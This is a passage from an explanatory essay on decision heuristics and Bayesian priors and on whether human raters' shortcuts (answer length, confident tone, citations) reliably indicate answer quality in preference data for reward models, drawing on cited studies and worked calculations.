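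Suppose there are N objects, of which a person recognises n, and a test consists of all possible pairs. Let α, the recognition validity, be the share of correct answers when the person recognises exactly one object and picks it. Let β, the knowledge validity, be the share of correct answers when the person recognises both and has to use other knowledge. When the person recognises neither, a guess is right half the time. The expected share of correct answers is

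f(n) = 2·(n/N)·((N − n)/(N − 1))·α + ((N − n)/N)·((N − n − 1)/(N − 1))·½ + (n/N)·((n − 1)/(N − 1))·β.

In each term, the proportion of pairs of one kind multiplies the accuracy on those pairs.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three Parisian sisters who take a test on the 100 largest German cities, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6. The youngest has heard of none of them and scores 50%. The eldest has heard of them all, so she can never use recognition, and scores 60%. The middle sister recognises 50. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,500 contain one city she recognises, 1,225 contain none and 1,225 contain two. Her expected score is

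(2,500 × 0.8 + 1,225 × 0.5 + 1,225 × 0.6) / 4,950 = 67.6%.

The best possible score under these assumptions is 68.1%, for someone who recognises 60 cities.

A less-is-more effect occurs whenever α is greater than β, provided that both stay constant as n changes. A person who recognises 99 of the 100 cities uses the recognition heuristic, with an accuracy of α, to judge the 99 pairs that include the unrecognised city. Once they learn that city's name, they judge those pairs using other knowledge, with an accuracy of β. Their accuracy on all other pairs stays the same, so with the sisters' numbers the score drops by 99 × 0.2 / 4,950, or 0.4 percentage points.

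The assumption that α and β stay constant is a strong one. Learning a new name changes the set of pairs from which α is calculated, so α tends to fall if the new city is large and rise if it is small. The example also assumes that the eldest sister's β is no higher than the middle sister's, even though the eldest has studied hard. In practice, people who recognise more cities usually know more about them too. If studying raised her β to 0.8, she would score higher than both sisters.

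Goldstein and Gigerenzer dealt with part of this problem in a simulation that let α vary. A program learned the names of 83 German cities, starting with those that most students at the University of Chicago recognised, and took a test on all pairs after each one. In some runs it also learned facts about the cities and applied take-the-best to them. With two good cues, knowing everything about all 83 cities produced fewer correct answers than recognising only 23. With nine cues the effect almost vanished, though complete knowledge still scored slightly below the peak. So the effect doesn't depend on constant validities, but additional good cues weaken it.

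There is less evidence from people. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio is larger. Around two thirds of the Americans correctly said San Diego, as did all of the Germans, many of whom had never heard of San Antonio. In a larger study, 50 Turkish students who knew little about English football forecast 63% of cup matches correctly, against 66% for 54 British students. The Turkish students did impressively for people who knew so little, but this isn't a less-is-more effect, because the British students did better.

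Later experiments have had mixed results, possibly because the predicted effect is small. Under the formula, with the sisters' values of α and β, someone who recognises 80 cities should score 66.1%, only two points below the peak. Differences of that size are hard to detect among a few dozen participants. The effect follows from the formula and appears in some data, but it's probably too small to matter in most comparisons between people who know a moderate amount and people who know a lot.

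### Do people rely on recognition alone?

Researchers also disagree about whether people actually use the heuristic. In an experiment by Goldstein and Gigerenzer, 22 Chicago students picked the recognised city in 90% of the pairs where they recognised only one. But someone who weighed everything they knew would often pick the same city, since the facts people know about large cities tend to be signs of their size. The result therefore doesn't prove that the students used the heuristic.

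A stricter test gives people a reason to reject the object they recognise. Richter and Späth taught German participants which American cities had international airports, a good indicator of a city's size. Participants chose a recognised city as larger than an unrecognised one 98% of the time when they knew it had an airport, and 82% of the time when they knew it had none. Richter and Späth saw this drop as clear evidence that people combine recognition with other knowledge. Gigerenzer and Brighton analysed the 28 participants individually and found that 17 of them chose the recognised city in at least 31 of 32 cases even when they knew it had no airport.

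Hilbig and Richter replied that only participants who followed the rule at least 96% of the time should count as users, which left nine participants. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics*, objected that no model of human judgment reaches 96% and that their critics had not specified a rival model. They cite a study by Marewski and colleagues that tested five models in which other knowledge can outweigh recognition. None predicted people's choices better than the recognition heuristic. In other work, Hilbig and two colleagues estimated that 63 to 77% of judgments came from using the heuristic. The two camps are closer than their language suggests. Many people rely on recognition alone in this kind of task, and a sizeable minority of judgments involve something else.

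People also seem to rely on recognition more when it is a better cue. Recognition is an 86% valid cue to the population of Swiss cities but only 51% valid, close to chance, for their distance from Interlaken. Pohl found that participants' choices agreed with the recognition heuristic in 89% of judgments about population and 54% of those about distance.

Brighton and Gigerenzer limit the recognition heuristic to inferences from memory, with names people have come across in ordinary life. A rater has both answers on the screen, so the heuristic can explain at most part of the judgment, such as trusting the answer that cites a hospital the rater has heard of. Rules like take-the-best and tallying are closer to the rater's situation, but the evidence that people use take-the-best is also mixed. Bergert and Nosofsky compared it with a model that weighs and adds all the cues, and concluded that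 the vast majority of their participants used take-the-best. In an experiment by Newell and Shanks, only three of 16 participants looked up cues in order of validity after 60 practice trials. Gigerenzer and Brighton answer that the practice was too short, because two of the cues had validities of 70% and 69%, and telling them apart takes at least 100 trials. This is a fair defence of the participants, but it also means that people often won't have enough experience to rank similar cues correctly.

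### Which environments favour which rule

Take-the-best, which stops at the first cue that distinguishes two objects, always makes the same choice as adding up the weights of all the cues if each cue outweighs all the later ones together. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, an object that wins on the first cue and loses on the other three is still ahead by 8 to 7. Psychologists call such weights noncompensatory, because no combination of later cues can make up for an earlier one.

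A similar condition applies to validities when the cues are independent of each other once the truth is known. A cue with validity v gives odds of v/(1 − v), and the odds multiply. Validities of 90%, 75% and 60% give odds of 9, 3 and 1.5. If the best cue favours object A and the others favour B, the odds are 9 / (3 × 1.5), or 2 to 1 for A, so take-the-best can ignore the weaker cues and still make the better choice. With validities of 80%, 75% and 70%, the same conflict gives odds for A of 4 / (3 × 2.33), so B is the right choice with a probability of 64%. Tallying is better here, because counting cues equally does little harm when they are about equally good.

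The same arithmetic applies to a rater. Suppose that an answer with a visible factual error is the worse one in 90% of pairs, and that the longer answer is the better one in 70%. If the rater finds an error in the longer answer, the odds that the shorter one is better are 9 to 2.33, or nearly 4 to 1. A rater who checks for factual errors first, and uses length only if there are none, is using take-the-best in an environment that suits it.

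Correlated cues also favour take-the-best, because a second cue that nearly always agrees with the first adds little and can be skipped. Whether they favour tallying depends on the method it is compared with. Regression has trouble separating the effects of correlated cues, so its weights vary from sample to sample. Tallying avoids this problem because it estimates no weights, and Einhorn and Hogarth found in 1975 that correlated cues helped it against regression. But tallying counts the same evidence twice when cues overlap, and later work by Hogarth and Karelaia lists low redundancy among the conditions in which it does well. Raters may double count in this way, since long answers also tend to have more headings, examples and caveats.

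Often the choice of rule makes no difference. One object dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on one, and then any sensible rule picks it. A weaker condition, cumulative dominance, is enough if the judge knows the order of importance. Suppose A has the first and third of three cues and B has only the second. Counting from the most important cue down, A's running total is 1, 1, 2 and B's is 0, 1, 1, so A never falls behind. A then has the higher weighted sum whatever the exact weights, as long as they don't increase down the list. *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice* reports that such an option frequently exists when the cues are simple yes-or-no features. (Mönchengladbach and Mainz are an exception. Mainz trails after the football cue and leads at the end, which is why the two rules disagree.)

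In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek (2013) examined 51 natural environments and found that noncompensatory weights, dominance and cumulative dominance were all common. Simple rules could therefore match a weighted sum of all the cues, and occasionally beat it.

A shortage of experience favours both rules. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, Einhorn and Hogarth found that tallying does well when there are ten or fewer observed objects per cue. With so few cases, estimated weights mostly reflect chance, but a judge can still learn which way a cue points. If a cue has a validity of 80%, a judge who has seen one pair that the cue separates has an 80% chance of learning the right direction, and will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of later such pairs. A judge who goes by the majority of three pairs will be right in 74%, close to the limit of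 80%. Şimşek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, studied this kind of learning mathematically and on 63 natural data sets, and found that a few examples bring substantial progress.

Low predictability has much the same effect. Einhorn and Hogarth count predictability as low when the cues together explain half or less of the variation in outcomes. Noisier outcomes require more cases to estimate a weight to a given precision, so a sample that is ample for a predictable quantity is small for an unpredictable one. The quality of advice may well be hard to predict, at least from only the features a rater can see in two minutes.

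However, take-the-best isn't guaranteed to predict best, even in an environment that matches it. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues and a noncompensatory pattern, where take-the-best has no bias. A greedy version of the rule still predicted better because it happened to have lower variance. In a second environment, where all the cues were highly correlated with the outcome but differed in how many pairs they separated, plain take-the-best won. Although proofs about noncompensatory weights show that a judge who already knows the right cue order can ignore the later cues, they don't establish that take-the-best is the best way to learn from a sample.

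### Flexible models that do as well

Multiple regression is a weak benchmark by modern standards. In 2003 Chater and three colleagues used the German cities to compare take-the-best with a neural network, two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to remembered ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best equalled or beat all of them when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities. With larger samples, the other, more flexible methods did better.

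Brighton rightly objected in 2006 that Chater and colleagues had tested the methods on all the cities, including those the methods had learned from, which rewards overfitting. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best was the most accurate at every sample size, and an analysis of 20 data sets usually gave the same result.

But other methods can also reduce variance. Schulz, Speekenbrink and Meder (2016), in *Simple Trees in Complex Forests*, wrote a program that generates many versions of take-the-best with different cue orders, keeps those that succeed on random parts of the data, and lets them vote. On new German cities, it consistently did better than the original take-the-best, which beat a standard decision-tree method. Each version still decides by a single cue, but the program as a whole uses more cues and far more computation than the original rule. It predicts better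 because the versions' mistakes partly cancel out.

Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves mention ridge regression, which keeps every cue but shrinks the weights towards zero. The shrinkage adds bias but often reduces variance by more, so ridge regression can predict better than ordinary regression without discarding anything. In Bayesian terms, the shrinkage works like a prior, a view of which weights are likely before any data arrive. The comparison with ordinary regression therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a judge with little data needs some protection against chance patterns, and that ignoring cues or weights is a simple way to get it.

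Simple methods have done reasonably well in broader comparisons. *Estimating Quantities* (Woike, Hoffrage and Hertwig, 2012) compared two simple heuristics with machine-learning algorithms in 99 real-world environments. The algorithms fitted the known data better, but a simple heuristic was competitive on new data. *PMLBmini* (Knauer, Grimm and Rodner, 2024) tested neural networks and automated machine-learning systems on 44 data sets with at most 500 cases each. They often did not do appreciably better than plain logistic regression. This result supports using simple methods on small samples, but not relying on a single cue, because logistic regression weighs all the cues.

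Raters rarely find out which of two medical answers was right. With so little feedback to learn from, they may judge more accurately by a rough rule about length than by trying to weigh ten features. Variance is a much smaller problem for a developer who trains a reward model on many thousands of comparisons.

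## In what sense is a shortcut a prior?

A prior is how likely a judge thinks something is before examining the case at hand. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence to give a posterior, which is how likely the judge thinks it is afterwards. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) gives the example of a blood test that detects 99.5% of lung cancers and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. If 0.5% of patients like the one being tested have lung cancer, a positive result raises the probability that this patient has it to 33%. If a third of them have it, the same result raises the probability to 98%.

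If heuristics work like priors, as shrinkage does in ridge regression, a rater who favours the longer answer may be combining what they read with their experience of earlier answers.

### How a strong prior becomes tallying

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that certain Bayesian regression models turn into tallying and take-the-best when their priors become infinitely strong.

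In the first model, half-ridge, the judge knows which option each cue favours but not how much the cue matters. Before seeing any data, the judge assumes that each cue's weight has the known sign and follows half of a bell curve centred on zero. The prior is strong when the curve's width, η, is small, because large weights are then very unlikely.

Suppose that in ten comparisons cue A pointed to the right option nine times and cue B six times. The cues are uncorrelated, and the noise in the outcomes has a variance of 1. With a very weak prior, the expected weight of A is 2.4 times that of B. Strengthening the prior to η = 0.1 reduces this ratio to 1.3, and η = 0.01 reduces it to 1.03. Both weights shrink towards zero, but a choice between two options depends only on their ratio. As η approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1, and the model becomes tallying, which counts every cue equally.

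This prior amounts to a belief that the cues' effects are tiny compared with the noise, so that the judge can't tell from the data which cue is better. A judge can hold this prior without believing that the cues are equally good. The prior fits the earlier finding that tallying does well when outcomes are hard to predict.

### How a strong prior becomes take-the-best

Ordinary regression adjusts each cue's weight for its overlap with the other cues, while take-the-best and tallying ignore overlap. The second model of Parpart and colleagues has a prior that gradually removes this adjustment as it gets stronger. The model makes one prediction of the outcome for each cue. Each prediction can use all the cues, but the prior penalises weight on any cue other than the prediction's own. With no penalty, every prediction matches ordinary regression's. With an infinite penalty, each prediction uses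 only its own cue, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is that cue's validity.

For Mönchengladbach and Mainz, the football cue has a validity of 87%, which gives it a weight of 0.74 in favour of Mönchengladbach. The state capital and university cues have weights of 0.54 and 0.42 in favour of Mainz. A judge who follows only the strongest cue, as in take-the-best, picks Mönchengladbach. A judge who counts the cues on each side, as in tallying, picks Mainz.

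The prior therefore explains only what take-the-best and tallying have in common. The choice between them depends on a decision rule that the researchers add separately, so the claim that take-the-best "is" a prior is weaker than the same claim about tallying.

### Priors of intermediate strength

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the 20 data sets where take-the-best had beaten regression. They trained the models on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and tested them on the rest, with 1,000 random splits for each strength of the prior.

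In the half-ridge model, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best on all 20 data sets, whatever the number of comparisons. Tallying did worse than even regression with no prior, as long as the regression was also given the direction of each cue. This suggests that regression had done worse than tallying in earlier tests largely because it sometimes gave a cue the wrong sign.

The second model had to learn the directions from data, and the heuristics regained their usual advantage. With 10 or 20 comparisons, tallying beat ordinary regression on 11 of the data sets and take-the-best beat it on 18. But accuracy again generally peaked between the two extremes. More comparisons could reverse the result, as on a data set of house prices, where take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 comparisons but worse after 100.

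Parpart and colleagues conclude that giving some information little weight is better than ignoring it. They argue that heuristics succeed because the priors they imply roughly match the environment. Ignoring information is a side effect of making those priors infinitely strong, and it makes the heuristics somewhat less accurate.

More information is mathematically guaranteed never to hurt only if the judge's prior is correct, and Gigerenzer could reply that nobody knows the correct prior outside small worlds. The simulations also covered about 20 prior strengths, and a judge would have to choose one without seeing the test results. However, the best strength for a data set was about the same with 10 comparisons as with 115, so a judge who found a good strength early could keep it.

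Later work makes that choice less critical. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, first fit a heuristic to the data and then choose the weights w that minimise

(squared error on the training data) + θ × (squared distance between w and the heuristic's weights).

Ordinary ridge regression shrinks its weights toward zero instead of toward the heuristic's weights. As θ grows, ridge regression loses all its information, while the new method becomes the heuristic. With 50 training pairs from each of the same 20 data sets, the new method predicted well at every value of θ, but ridge regression got worse at high values. The researchers also tried a deliberately bad prior, with regression weights assigned to the wrong cues, and it did not protect the new method at high θ. This supports the view that a heuristic helps because of what it implies about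 the environment.

*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2020) links heuristics to probabilistic inference in another way, by deriving the judge's strategy from what the judge already knows. A judge who knows the directions of the cues weights them equally, and one who knows neither their directions nor their ranking uses a weighted combination.

Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, treat the order of the cues, their directions and the judge's rate of random slips as unknowns. With four cues there are 4! × 2⁴ = 384 versions of take-the-best, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one given the observed choices. They also simulate a situation close to the rater's, in which an agent knows the true value of every option but answers comparisons by take-the-best. A learner that accounts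 for the heuristic looks for the values that would have led the agent to give those answers.

Bogdan (2026) proves in *Free Energy Heuristics* that a judge who doesn't know how reliable their own evidence is should, under certain conditions, stop after a few good cues. Under a further condition, the resulting strategy is exactly take-the-best. This is compatible with the other proof, that using more information is always better, because the Bayesian judge in that proof doesn't face the explicit penalty Bogdan imposes for becoming more committed to a view of the evidence's reliability.

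### What goes into a label

Suppose the rater comparing a 120-word answer about a medicine with a 300-word one has read medical writing in which the longer of two answers was better 70% of the time. Before reading, the odds for the longer answer are 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. The rater then finds the shorter answer more specific, which is evidence of 2 to 1 in its favour. The posterior odds for the longer answer are 2.33 / 2, or 1.17 to 1, which is a 54% chance that it is better. The rater therefore picks the longer answer, although everything they could judge in the text favoured the shorter one.

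In general,

log odds that the longer answer is better = e + ln(v / (1 − v)),

where e is the logarithm of the odds from what the rater read, and v is how often the longer answer has been better in the rater's experience. The second term does the same work as b, the bonus for length in the Bradley-Terry formula with β fixed at 1. A v of 50% gives no bonus, 70% gives 0.85, and 73% gives the one-point bonus in the earlier example. (The formula assumes that length and the things the rater read are separate pieces of evidence. If the longer answer impressed the rater because it contained more facts, adding a bonus for length partly counts those facts twice.)

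If a shortcut is a prior, a label reflects the rater's posterior but records only which answer the rater thought was probably better. Suppose 100 raters see nothing other than length to separate two answers, and their shared prior makes each of them 70% sure that the longer one is better. All 100 may pick it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a unanimous vote implies a large difference in quality, so a reward model trained on such votes can learn too large a bonus for length even when the raters' belief about length was accurate. A mark such as "slightly better" would preserve some of the raters' uncertainty if the developer kept it for training.

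People also don't reliably combine priors and evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, participants practically ignored the starting odds. Bowers and Davis cite a study in which 95 of 100 doctors put the probability of disease after a positive test at roughly the test's detection rate. A rater's label may therefore reflect both prior and evidence but weight them incorrectly.

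### Two benefits of a prior

A good prior can help a judge in two ways, and only one of them gives a developer much reason to preserve raters' shortcuts.

First, it reduces variance, a benefit that shrinks as data accumulate. In the method of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues with a single cue that separates every pair, the estimated weight after n comparisons is

(n × estimate from the data + θ × prior estimate) / (n + θ).

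If θ is 50, the prior makes up half of the estimate after 50 comparisons and 1/2,001 of it after 100,000. A reward model learns from very many comparisons, so a developer can't justify its preference for length by pointing out that simple rules beat regression on small samples. That argument still has some force for unusual topics with few comparisons.

The second benefit is that the shortcut gives the rater information about what they can't check. If their experience with longer answers holds for the pairs they are judging, and nothing else separates two answers, choosing the longer one is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Collecting more labels doesn't shrink this 20-point advantage.

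In the simulations with houses and cities, more data could also correct a bad prior, because the data recorded the true outcomes. Preference data record only raters' choices, which are already influenced by the raters' priors, so more data can't be relied on to correct a bad prior.

A developer can sometimes replace the raters' impression that longer answers are better with a measurement. If doctors checked 400 pairs and found the longer answer better in 280, the developer would know how often the longer answer is better to within about five percentage points. The raters' impression is most valuable where nobody can afford such a check. It is only an average, though, so raters who rely on it give the same bonus to a long answer with the wrong dose as to one with the right dose.

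### The "just-so story" objection

Critics of Bayesian psychology think it is too easy to make a shortcut sound reasonable by calling it a prior. Jones and Love, who both later worked on the proofs about extreme priors, complained in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) that researchers rarely base their assumptions about the environment on measurement. Bowers and Davis added that researchers can adjust the prior, how evidence bears on it, or the value placed on each outcome until almost any behaviour looks optimal. They called such explanations "just so" stories, and argued that if the results had been different, researchers would have produced another model in which the behaviour was also optimal.

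The formula for the length bonus shows how easily this could happen with raters. A developer who measures a bonus of 2 can say that raters believe longer answers are better 88% of the time. A bonus of −1, which means that raters favour shorter answers, corresponds to a belief of 27%. Every bonus matches some belief, so calculating the belief from the labels provides no evidence that it is true. A developer could also explain any remaining mismatch by assuming that raters value thoroughness for its own sake.

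In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) defend Bayesian modelling by distinguishing the framework from the models built with it. Nobody can refute the framework directly, any more than the germ theory of disease, but a specific model makes predictions that can fail. They add that Bayesian researchers usually want to explain behaviour and seldom to prove it optimal. Bowers and Davis replied that it isn't always clear how such an explanation differs from saying that people perform almost optimally.

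Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, distinguishes flexibility from vagueness. A model with an adjustable parameter is flexible, but it makes definite predictions once a researcher sets the parameter. Some models have no parameters to adjust. Harris and Hahn, for example, asked participants to judge from the reports of unreliable witnesses how likely a body was to lie in a given area of a map, and the task itself fixed the priors. In experiments of the 1960s, people drew coloured poker chips from bags whose contents the researchers had chosen. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, insist that their field pays close attention to the structure of the environment.

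These replies defend Bayesian modelling in general fairly well, but they are less useful for defending a particular shortcut. Griffiths and colleagues themselves agree that a claim of optimality needs strong constraints on its assumptions. Their example is a study of people's everyday predictions, in which the researchers took the priors from measured distributions of the quantities being predicted. The claim that raters favour length because length really indicates quality is a claim of optimality, so it needs such constraints too.

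Even when researchers measure priors, their choice of tasks can skew the results. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues that Bayesian researchers undermine their conclusions by how they select both tasks and models. Someone who tests raters only on medical questions, where long answers happen to be better, could make the shortcut look more reliable than it is. Critics of heuristics can make a shortcut look less reliable than it is by choosing questions where it fails, such as the one about New York and Rome.

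### How to test whether a rater's shortcut is a good prior

A developer can make the claim testable by defining the environment before looking at the labels. The definition could be "pairs of answers from these two models to questions that patients sent in March", since "medical questions" is too vague. The developer then draws pairs at random, has doctors decide which answer is better without using the raters' labels, and counts how often they choose the longer one.

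The next step is to measure how much weight raters give to length. A good measure is the point of indifference, which is how strongly the content must favour the shorter answer before raters choose it half the time. This is more informative than the share of pairs in which raters pick the longer answer, because longer answers may also be better in ways the raters can see. Researchers could estimate the point of indifference by having raters compare versions of an answer that differ only in length, and pairs in which the shorter answer has a known advantage.

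Suppose the doctors find the longer answer better in 60% of pairs, while the raters are indifferent when the content favours the shorter one by 2.7 to 1. The justified bonus for length is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, and the raters' bonus is ln(2.7), or about 1. The raters are right to favour length here, but they give it more than twice the justified weight. Removing the whole bonus would overcorrect, because it would discard the justified 0.41 along with the excess 0.59. If the two bonuses matched, the developer would have good evidence that the shortcut works as an accurate prior in this environment.

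A match could still be a coincidence, because raters might happen to enjoy long answers by about the right amount. The developer could tell raters that a doctor has confirmed the accuracy of both answers, and see how much of the preference remains as a matter of taste. The developer could also compare subjects. If longer answers are better in medicine but not in law, raters with experience of both should favour length less in law. People made this kind of adjustment in the experiment with Swiss cities, where they relied on recognition much more when judging population than when judging distance.

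### Saving effort at some cost in accuracy

Parpart and colleagues leave open two explanations for why people seem to use heuristics when intermediate priors predict best. The better calculation may be too demanding, so people accept an easier approximation. Or people may actually perform something like the better calculation and only appear to follow a simple rule.

The first possibility resembles resource rationality, the idea that people make the best use of limited time and mental capacity. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best heuristic for a situation as the one that maximises

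(expected value of the resulting decision) − (expected cost of the time and mental effort).

People don't need to solve this problem each time they decide because, according to Lieder and Griffiths, evolution and learning have usually solved it already by giving them suitable heuristics.

Suppose that a correct label is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing. Judging by length takes almost no time and is right 70% of the time. Looking up the dose takes five minutes and is right 95% of the time. The extra 0.25 justifies the five minutes only if a minute of the rater's time is worth less than 0.05. A busy rater might sensibly judge by length, though the label is less likely to be correct, and a rater with free time should look up the dose. Under ecological rationality, by contrast, a heuristic can be the more accurate method even when the rater has unlimited time.

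Resource rationality faces the same "just-so" objection, because a researcher who is free to choose how heavily to weigh effort against accuracy can justify almost any amount of carelessness. It also isn't obvious in advance whether people will err by doing too little or too much. Lieder and Griffiths report that people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving gathered more information than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the theory as a way to build models of thinking rather than as a new standard for grading it.

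The formula also counts only the costs and benefits to the person deciding. A rater who earns a fixed sum per comparison spends the five minutes, while the developer and later users get most of the benefit from a correct label. Going by length may then be the rater's best choice even if its validity is barely above 50%, so the fact that it is rational in this sense is weak evidence that length is a good guide to quality. A developer could test for this by paying raters for the extra time and for each label that a doctor later confirms. If their preference for length shrinks, they were using it partly to save effort. If it doesn't, they may be relying on a prior about something they still can't check, or they may just like long answers.

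## Do the shortcuts raters use track the quality of answers?

Researchers have studied much more often what raters favour than whether they are right to favour it. Most studies of whether raters are right use questions with one correct answer, so there is more evidence about correctness than about clarity, tact or usefulness.

### Length

Length is a sign of quality when writing takes knowledge and effort. A student who hasn't done the reading soon runs out of things to say, so longer exam answers tend to be better. But a language model can produce 300 words about a medicine as easily as 120, whether or not it gets the dose right.

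Longer answers usually contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed that an answer's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, depends on its "desirability" and its "information mass". Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information, which they measured with a statistic that doesn't count repetition. They had GPT-4 write answers in several styles and then judge them against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row lost to a single ordinary answer, and so did illogical or biased answers with about the same information mass.

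GPT-4 was therefore not simply rewarding word count. However, an invented dose adds as much information mass as a correct one, so the result doesn't show that the longer answers were more accurate. The judges were also models, and the work dates from 2024. A small check with human judges gave a similar result. People preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to standard reference answers 62% of the time, and its concise answers 11%. Against reference answers of similar length, the figures were 56% and 30%. Matching the lengths roughly halved the distance of both figures from 50%.

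People also seem to want longer answers more for some questions than for others. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search. They added a term for length, much like the bonus b, to the Bradley-Terry model. The term's coefficient was 0.334 over all questions but 0.156 for simple factual lookups.

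Length is a poor cue if only correctness matters. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*. Correct responses had a median length of 280 tokens (word fragments), and incorrect ones 256. The reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen correct response is longer than an incorrect one about 52% of the time. By the formula for a justified length bonus, this justifies a bonus of ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08 points, compared with one point in the earlier example. When the models also received a report of relevant medical evidence, the relation between length and correctness disappeared.

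In models that write out long chains of reasoning, incorrect responses are often longer than correct ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports this pattern for nearly all the models tested. In *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek R1 averaged 8,118 characters of reasoning when it was wrong and 3,648 when it was right. Hard questions might cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) also found a negative correlation between length and correctness, and left that explanation open.

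A rater compares two answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't explain a difference between them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) comes closer to this situation. Each model attempted the same task in ten simulated conversations, and the researchers compared the runs with the shortest replies to those with the longest. On five of six tasks, performance was 10 to 50% better with the shortest replies. The simulated user revealed the task piece by piece, so the result may not apply to single answers.

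These studies therefore give little support to raters who favour longer answers because they seem more likely to be correct. Users may still be better off with a longer answer that mentions exceptions and side effects, and how much length helps depends on the question.

### Confident tone and ease of reading

Confidence is a good cue among people who know the limits of their knowledge and are embarrassed when they are wrong. If a colleague says "I'm sure" only about things she has checked, her confidence is evidence that she is right.

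Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people could use the tone of AI answers to judge whether they were correct. Their 301 participants read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that it was correct. The researchers calculated how often a correct answer received a higher estimate than an incorrect one, which would be 50% for guesses. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored 59 to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, scored 75 to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained information about the answers' reliability that the explanations largely failed to convey.

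Participants trusted an answer much more when it began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, but length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with only a statement of confidence.

The researchers then kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these trials, participants were considerably better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Trusting a confident answer was a reasonable shortcut, and it worked once confident wording was linked to accuracy. This is a clear example of ecological rationality, though the models were older and participants judged one answer at a time. The result also suggests that a developer can sometimes make a cue more reliable instead of training a reward model to ignore it.

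Psychologists have also found that people are more inclined to believe a statement when it is easy to read or sounds familiar. This tendency has some basis in ordinary reading, because people encounter many true statements repeatedly and a writer who understands a subject can usually explain it clearly. But language models write smoothly even about subjects they get wrong, so smooth prose is much weaker evidence that their answers are true.

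Readability can also affect how well a rater checks an answer. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants answered questions using AI responses of different lengths, some of which were incorrect. They were more accurate with medium-length responses than with short ones, while long responses gave no comparable benefit. A rater who prefers a readable answer may therefore be choosing the one they can judge best, which is useful even if readable answers are no more likely to be correct.

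### Citations

Citations are better evidence of an answer's quality when readers check them, because an author who cites sources that don't support the argument risks being caught.

Search Arena users favoured answers that cited more sources, with a coefficient of 0.209. For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model read the cited web pages and decide whether each one supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Users apparently rewarded the presence of a citation with little regard for its content. (The analysis is correlational. Models that search more widely might give better answers and also cite more irrelevant pages.)

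Users did pay some attention to where the information came from. They favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and disfavoured answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or out of date for current events.

Researchers who judged answers in their own fields behaved differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed two datasets in which raters judged answers to scientific questions and had access to the cited sources. The study estimated how an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on one feature grows by one standard deviation, with other features held constant.

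| Feature | SciArena (12,249 comparisons) | ResearchQA (169 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| More citations in total | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| Citations that don't match the reference list | not measured | −10.1 points |
| Longer answer | −1.2 points (not significant) | +21.4 points |

The dislike of citations only appears to contradict the Search Arena result. Hou and colleagues separated the variety of sources from the total number of citations, so a higher total at the same variety largely means citing the same sources again. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, which is closer to variety. The clearest difference is that the researchers penalised mismatched citations, which can indicate an invented reference. We would expect this from raters who know how citations should work and can look them up.

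Experts judged both datasets, but length had little or no apparent effect on their preferences in SciArena and a larger effect than anything else measured in ResearchQA. A developer's conclusion about how much experts care about length would therefore depend on which dataset they used.

Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs. Unlike the human raters, the models did not reliably penalise mismatched citations. Their preference for an answer fell when the researchers replaced its sources' publication years with wrong ones, but it fell more for random past years than for future years, which are obviously impossible.

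### Lists, technical terms and agreement with the user

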